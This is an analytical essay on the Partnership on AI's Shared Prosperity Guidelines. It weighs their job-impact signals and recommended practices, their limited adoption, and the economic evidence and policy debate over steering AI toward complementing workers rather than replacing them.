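Klinova and Korinek's seven questions had also shown that a chatbot would displace agents, but did not cover the recordings or the harder calls. The company would now need a way to mitigate each risk. It could pay agents for their recordings and let them refuse, make it easy for customers to reach a person, and give the remaining agents higher pay or more time per call. It would also have to help or compensate the agents who lost their jobs. The Partnership on AI calls it "a political question" how large the benefit to customers must be to justify job losses.

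The above-zero rule makes it hard to distinguish between systems. Almost any workplace software could conceivably make a job harder or treat some group unfairly, so an assessor who applies the rule strictly will mark many of the risks for most products. The assessor will also mark many of the opportunities, so very few systems will fail for having none.

Counting signals doesn't help either. The coaching software in the Indian call centers monitors agents, can limit their autonomy and sometimes affects their performance reviews. It could easily show more risk signals than a chatbot that replaces the agents altogether, because some signals, such as shortened breaks, apply only to workers who still have their jobs.

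Signals about established facts, such as whether workers asked for a product or agreed to the use of their data, do distinguish one system from another. For the other signals, real comparison has to come from the later steps, when the assessor considers who would suffer and how badly. The rule is reasonable for a first screening, where missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. The Partnership on AI seems to have intended this use, since its *Learn About the Guidelines* recommends further analysis of the areas the signals identify and suggests Korinek's model for it.

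### What companies, governments and unions should do

The Guidelines list 15 practices for organizations that create AI and 17 for organizations that use it. Some are modest, such as explaining to workers how a system operates, while others would cost companies money or reduce their control.

The Guidelines' standard for worker participation is one of their most demanding. To earn the signal for developing a system together with workers, a company must give them enough power to end the project if it would cause unacceptable harm that nobody can remove. The practices are a little weaker, since they call for "genuine decision-making power" but require only that companies take workers seriously on whether to end a project. Under the Guidelines, companies that use AI should also stay neutral when their workers organize or form a union.

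The 2023 Guidelines recommend that AI creators build systems that complement workers, especially those on low wages. They define a system as complementing a group of workers if demand for the group's labor rises when the system gets cheaper, and as substituting for the group if demand falls. They also recommend that creators pay data labelers more than the local living wage and include the Guidelines or similar rules in their sales contracts.

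Under the Guidelines, companies that use AI should share productivity gains with workers through higher wages, longer paid leave or a shorter week at the same pay. The Guidelines measure this by the share of revenue spent on wages and benefits, excluding those of top executives. If wage rates stayed the same, payroll at Korinek's fast-food chain would fall from 52.5 to 49.8 percent of revenue, so the chain would fail the test even though its total payroll had grown. Revenue is easier to find in a company's accounts than value added, but it can mislead. If ingredients became more expensive and the chain raised its prices to match, the workers' share would fall even though the chain treated them no worse.

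The Guidelines recommend that organizations that create or use AI publicly commit to disclosing severe risks to jobs, with each setting its own threshold for severity. As an example for creators, the Guidelines suggest disclosing all the risk signals of any system that cost more than $1 million in computing and data labeling to train. For users, they suggest disclosure once AI has cut costs or raised revenue by more than 5 percent in total.

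Governments could build the assessment into technical standards and AI regulation, or carry it out themselves before offering tax breaks to an industry. They could also use it to anticipate unemployment claims and lost income tax. The Partnership on AI says the US Department of Labor drew on the Guidelines in 2024. Unions could use the signals to audit a system, train their members or find clauses to propose in contract negotiations. Union use may be the most practical, because a union can go through the list of signals without the employer's permission.

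Twelve members of the Steering Committee endorsed the Guidelines, as did United for Respect, which hoped to use them to evaluate employers. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI offered to help refine them, and Lama Nachman of Intel offered to help test them, but neither promised that her company would follow the practices. Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payments company Venmo, wrote in his endorsement that, given companies' incentives and their poor record at retraining, he expected the easiest way for them to profit from AI would be "a reduction in workforce size". He hoped policymakers were working on ways to redistribute profits to the people who would need new jobs, a subject the drafters had left out of the Guidelines.

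### From targets to signals

The Guidelines omit shared prosperity targets, the verifiable commitments at the center of the Agenda. A company can complete the assessment in private without having a goal to meet.

The Partnership seems to have dropped the targets late. In September 2022, Bell ended her report by announcing work on "commitments and targets" for job quality. Her biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2023* still described her as leading the design of corporate targets. The Guidelines do not explain the change, and neither does *Steering AI for shared prosperity* (Klinova and Bell, 2023), a brief on the lessons of the Initiative's first three years.

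The brief does defend voluntary norms in general terms. Klinova and Bell admit that groups like theirs can't enforce anything, but say they can experiment more freely than governments and test ideas that international agreements and national laws later adopt. The difficulty of verifying job losses at competing firms probably also influenced the decision, but this is an inference. The Guidelines largely leave open the Initiative's original question of how to measure a company's progress.

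The change had some advantages. The assessment covers job quality, which had proved hardest to measure in drafting the Agenda, and it can be done before a product exists, when changing the design is still cheap. But the change reduced credibility. By Klinova's reasoning in 2021, a company can easily say it follows the Guidelines, so the claim isn't credible unless the company publishes the assessment and lets workers confirm it.

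The Guidelines also reverse an earlier position on whether to add up an AI system's good and bad effects. Klinova and Korinek had weighed the labor demand that a system creates against the demand it displaces, and Korinek's five channels lead to a net number of jobs. The Guidelines "strongly oppose" the idea of a net benefit. Benefits and harms usually fall on different groups, so the Guidelines treat netting as incompatible with an approach based on human rights.

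The 2023 Guidelines call for companies to address the harm to people who lose out, even when the net effect is a gain. This is reasonable, since an agent who loses a job in Manila gets nothing from a new engineering job in Seattle. In economists' terms, a net gain can show that the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but not that they will.

But most useful technologies eliminate somebody's job, and a company choosing between two products needs to know which would do less damage. A product that eliminates 50 jobs and creates 5,000 can have the same signals as one that does the reverse. The Guidelines also don't consistently refuse to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. They accept that a system can increase labor demand "on balance", and they recommend calculating how much consumers gain for each job lost. They mention American tariffs on tires that cost consumers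 about $0.9 million for every job saved and call that price implausibly high, a judgment that requires weighing consumers' losses against workers' gains.

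## How the Guidelines have been used and whether steering can work

### Use since 2023

When the Partnership on AI released the Guidelines, it asked for endorsements and also wanted organizations to use them. It planned a library of examples and offered "limited implementation collaborations". More than three years later, its main example is the US Department of Labor. The Partnership's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) says the department took the Guidelines as a "north star" for its 2024 principles on equity and job quality. This is the Partnership's own account, and it describes influence on a set of principles rather than use of the Guidelines to assess an AI system.

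CECP, a group that advises large companies on their social role, based a diagnostic tool for employers partly on the Guidelines. Searches turned up no completed Job Impact Assessment by a company, union or government, though organizations may have done some privately. On its page about the Initiative, the Partnership on AI names no adopters and writes that it must also address how to motivate companies to commit. The lack of published assessments is not surprising, because an assessment takes work, publishing one invites criticism, and a company faces no penalty for doing neither.

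The Partnership's later labor work dealt with people who label data for AI companies and with workers' influence over AI in their workplaces. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) says that efforts to make AI more transparent "largely omit impacts on workers". In 2026 the Partnership formed a Labor and Economy Steering Committee, and in July it held a workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust for 46 people from AI laboratories, unions, civil society and international bodies.

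Participants worked through two versions of 2030. In "Slow", AI improves gradually and people lose hours and stable earnings more than jobs. In "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Participants then looked for measures worth starting in 2026 in either case. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) lists the proposals that drew more support. For the United States, these were taxes on wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, public services that do not depend on having a job, more generous unemployment insurance and much more training. None of these directly concerns which AI systems companies build, but two of the global proposals do: public purchasing rules that require impact assessments, and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

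This is a considerable change of emphasis from the Initiative, which had concentrated on companies because it believed others were already studying what governments should do. Many participants also doubted that their proposals would be enough in the "Fast" scenario. The Partnership plans to use the workshop's results to update the Guidelines, but searches found no revised version as of early December 2026.

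### What earlier technologies did to workers

The project assumes that how workers fare depends on the kind of technology firms adopt. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) tests this assumption on American workers.

They first had GPT-4 sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine ones. They then identified breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones, and measured how closely each patent's text matched each task's description. They counted workers as exposed to labor-saving technology if their industry's new patents matched their occupation's routine tasks, and as exposed to labor-augmenting technology, which helps people do their work, if the patents matched its non-routine tasks. They used Social Security records from 1978 to 2016 to follow individuals' earnings, even after people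 changed employers or occupations.

Exposure to labor-saving technology reduced workers' earnings. The loss affected factory and office workers, with and without degrees, and varied little with age. More than half of it came from people who changed employers and took a large cut in earnings, most of them probably after losing their jobs. Total wages rose in occupations exposed to labor-augmenting technology, mainly because firms employed more people. New entrants earned more, but people already in those jobs earned somewhat less, especially if they were older or better paid than their peers, apparently because the technology made their skills less valuable.

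Kogan and colleagues compared similar workers in different occupations and industries and removed changes that affected a whole industry or occupation in a given year. They also predicted exposure from earlier breakthroughs in various fields of technology, to rule out that firms had invented things in response to the job market. The estimates barely changed, so there is good reason to think the technology caused at least part of the effect.

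These results support the Initiative's premise about labor demand, but they suggest a problem with the Guidelines' definition of a complementary system, which depends only on demand for a group's labor. A system could meet that definition while the group's current members lose earnings to newcomers, so an assessor would have to consider demand and current members' earnings separately. Both kinds of technology also raised earnings for other workers in the same industry. The records end in 2016, well before today's AI.

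### Early evidence on AI

For AI itself, the most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their earlier study to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

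The gap came from less hiring, and young people in exposed occupations were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs. This makes the harm hard for a company to see. American employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, according to the Partnership on AI, which notes that some may have used it as an excuse for overhiring after the pandemic. People who are never hired don't appear in counts like this, and they can't take part in a Job Impact Assessment, which relies on consulting the workers affected.

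Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on whether people in each occupation used its model, Claude, to automate tasks or to complement their own work. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automating use. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations with more complementary use. Both results are what one would expect from the Agenda, although the pattern for complementary use was mixed in more recent usage data.

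None of this proves that AI caused the gap. Controlling for interest rates or remote work hardly changes it, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. With all three controls, the difference is 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Education might explain the gap instead, or it might be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. Some of the differences also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI diagnosis flawed and think another explanation is the most plausible.

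The age pattern also differs from that in the patent study, where new entrants gained from augmenting technology and labor-saving technology hurt all ages about equally. The two studies do not contradict each other, because one measures the number of jobs and the other measures individual earnings. However, a company could not safely assume that AI will affect the same people as earlier technologies did.

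Call centers allow a more direct comparison with the Initiative's work, because Klinova and Korinek used a customer service chatbot as their example in 2021. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. Most of the workers who left did not do well. About 11 percent went into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

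Klinova and Korinek predicted both the displacement and the competition for other low-paid jobs. But the outsourcing industry is still growing in the Philippines, which they named as one of the countries most at risk. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry's workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025. That figure includes information technology and other office services, so call centers could be shrinking even as the industry grows. AI may also be helping to move the work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labor more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The 2021 method had no question about work moving between countries this way.

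Revelio Labs found that call center employment in middle-income countries tracked other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind it. A general slump in office work therefore cannot explain the decline, and relocation cannot explain a fall in the worldwide total. But the evidence that AI is the cause is based on timing, and other changes specific to call centers could have contributed.

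### The dispute over pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a new and more developed argument for steering in *Building pro-worker AI*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five kinds of technology: those that augment labor, augment capital, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. They think only the last can be relied on to help workers, so their standard is stricter than the Agenda's neutrality toward labor.

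In Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the market produces too little AI of this kind. Acemoglu had already argued that this is partly because some of its benefits go uncounted. They also blame past investment in automation, which makes further automation easier, and the industry's widespread belief in automation as a goal. They consider nine policies, including public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform and stronger antitrust enforcement. They want to discourage what they call "expertise theft" by giving workers legal rights over the use of their know-how, an idea that is new since the Agenda. Call center agents, for example, could then charge for the use of their recordings to train a chatbot.

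The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors rapid innovation, rejected nearly all of this. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* argues that much of the growth in living standards has come from doing old tasks with fewer people. If a robot lets fewer electricians install the same amount of cable, the others can do different work, and the country has both the cable and whatever they produce. People also dislike many of the jobs that machines could take, such as packing boxes by hand. ITIF would therefore help displaced workers retrain and leave the technology alone. It warns that a country that discourages automation will lose investment and jobs to countries that don't.

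ITIF argues that displaced workers recover, citing a government survey of people who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent had found work again, and most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. But those in full-time jobs were only part of the 66 percent, so most of the displaced workers may have been worse off. The survey also covers job losses of every kind, and the patent study and the call center data both show people ending up with lower pay. ITIF's case is stronger for the wider economy, because the patent study found gains for other workers in the same industry.

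ITIF also somewhat misrepresents its opponents. It accuses them of wanting to prevent anyone from losing a job, yet it quotes their statement that the other four kinds of technology are not "necessarily socially undesirable". And it doesn't answer their claim that the market neglects worker-friendly AI even when such AI would be productive. If that claim is right, steering would not necessarily make the country poorer.

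The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, objects to steering for almost the opposite reason. It agrees with ITIF that technology raises living standards, but it does not expect the gains to reach workers automatically. It points out that since 1979, only the best-paid tenth of American workers have seen their wages grow at close to the rate of productivity growth. It blames the decline of unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment, all of which strengthened employers. In the late 1990s, most workers' wages grew well because unemployment was low, even as the internet spread and productivity growth rose sharply.

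The Economic Policy Institute gives an example of how focusing on technology can mislead. In the mid-2010s, many employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Banning the software would have helped some of these people, but other unemployed applicants would have lost out, because there were too few jobs. More public and private spending would have created jobs for both groups. The institute concludes that few labor policies aimed specifically at AI would do much good, though it supports clauses about AI in union contracts.

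This criticism applies to the evidence behind the Agenda. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from falling labor shares, which can also result from workers having less bargaining power. But bargaining power does not easily explain the results of Kogan and colleagues, who found that workers lost more in the combinations of occupation and industry where new patents matched their routine tasks. A nationwide decline of unions would not by itself produce that pattern. Technology seems to have its own effect, and employers' power helps determine how large the loss is and who gets the gain.

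The two approaches also overlap in practice. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson include a stronger voice for workers among their policies, and the Guidelines ask employers to stay neutral when workers organize. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) treats "steers" as one of four kinds of policy, alongside "brakes", "buffers" and "shifts". The case for bargaining power is more secure than the case for steering because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what a technology will do.

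### General-purpose models

Such forecasts have become harder since 2021. The drafters mostly had single-purpose products in mind, such as a chatbot for a call center. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. One customer may have it draft replies for an agent to correct, while another lets the same model answer callers on its own. The payroll study relies on this variation to separate automating from complementary uses of Claude.

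The AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), which draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans, makes this a general objection. It argues that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses, and that no plan made in Washington can control them. The objection applies equally to a developer's plan. Participants at the Partnership's workshop preferred to deal with risks before a system is in use rather than pause it afterward, but a developer can't assess the effects of uses that its customers have yet to invent.

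Developers still have some influence beyond the license restrictions that the Agenda discussed. They decide whether to sell an assistant that leaves decisions to its user or an agent that finishes the job alone, and how much to charge for each. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also see what people ask it to do. Anthropic, for example, has published usage data by occupation, which is more than the Agenda expected a software seller to know.

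Usage data would not be enough for a jobs target, though. A law firm's junior staff may use a model only to improve their own drafts, and the firm may still hire fewer of them next year. The developer can see the drafting but not the hiring. If it releases the model for others to run on their own machines, it may not see the drafting either, and it has less control over the model. The workshop's global group nevertheless favored wider access to open-source models, because it lets poorer countries adapt AI to local languages and needs.

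Most of the responsibility for general-purpose models has to lie with the organizations that use them, because those organizations know which tasks they are automating and whom they have stopped hiring. But there are far more of them than there are AI developers, so an approach that relies on persuading a few companies is much less appealing.

### If AI can do most paid work

Steering toward labor also assumes that people will still have work worth paying for. In 2021 Klinova and Korinek wrote that the AI industry should avoid a "massive elimination of jobs" and make the adjustment to a new economic reality less costly for workers and taxpayers. On this view, steering eases the transition but does not have to prevent it. Klinova took the same view at the webinar.

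Korinek has since developed the point with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), they asked how to guide innovation so that it creates better-paid jobs, and gave intelligent assistants as an example of what to encourage. In the 2026 version, they also examine the limits of steering. They find that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology makes labor less valuable, but that past a critical threshold its benefits decline and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

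An invented example shows why there could be a threshold. Suppose a government can steer technology so that wages rise by 10 percent but total output falls by 1 percent. Or it can take the same amount from owners of capital and give it to workers, losing a quarter of the money to administration and weaker incentives.

| Economy | Owners lose | Workers gain from steering | Workers gain from transfers |
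|---|---|---|---|
| Output 100, wages 60 | 7 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Output 300, wages 15 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

In the first economy, steering gives workers more than transfers do for the same cost to owners. In the second, wages are such a small share of income that raising them by a tenth achieves little, and transfers are better. The result depends on how well transfers work. If only 30 percent of the transferred money reached workers, steering would be slightly better even in the second economy. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise find that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient.

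Korinek's more recent work suggests how soon this might matter. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the economy to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Output would then have to be a third larger for workers as a group to earn what they did before. These are scenarios, not forecasts. Even in the extreme one, wages are still a large part of income in 2030, but voluntary guidelines would have very little time to change what companies build.

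Beyond the threshold, Korinek and Stiglitz would still steer technology, but increasingly toward human well-being rather than worker productivity. Work also provides things that a transfer does not replace. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* lists identity, meaning, status and social connections among them.

The threshold would probably come at different times in different countries. A rich country with an effective tax system could switch to redistribution fairly early. Workers in the Philippines would depend on steering for longer, because redistribution across borders is weak.
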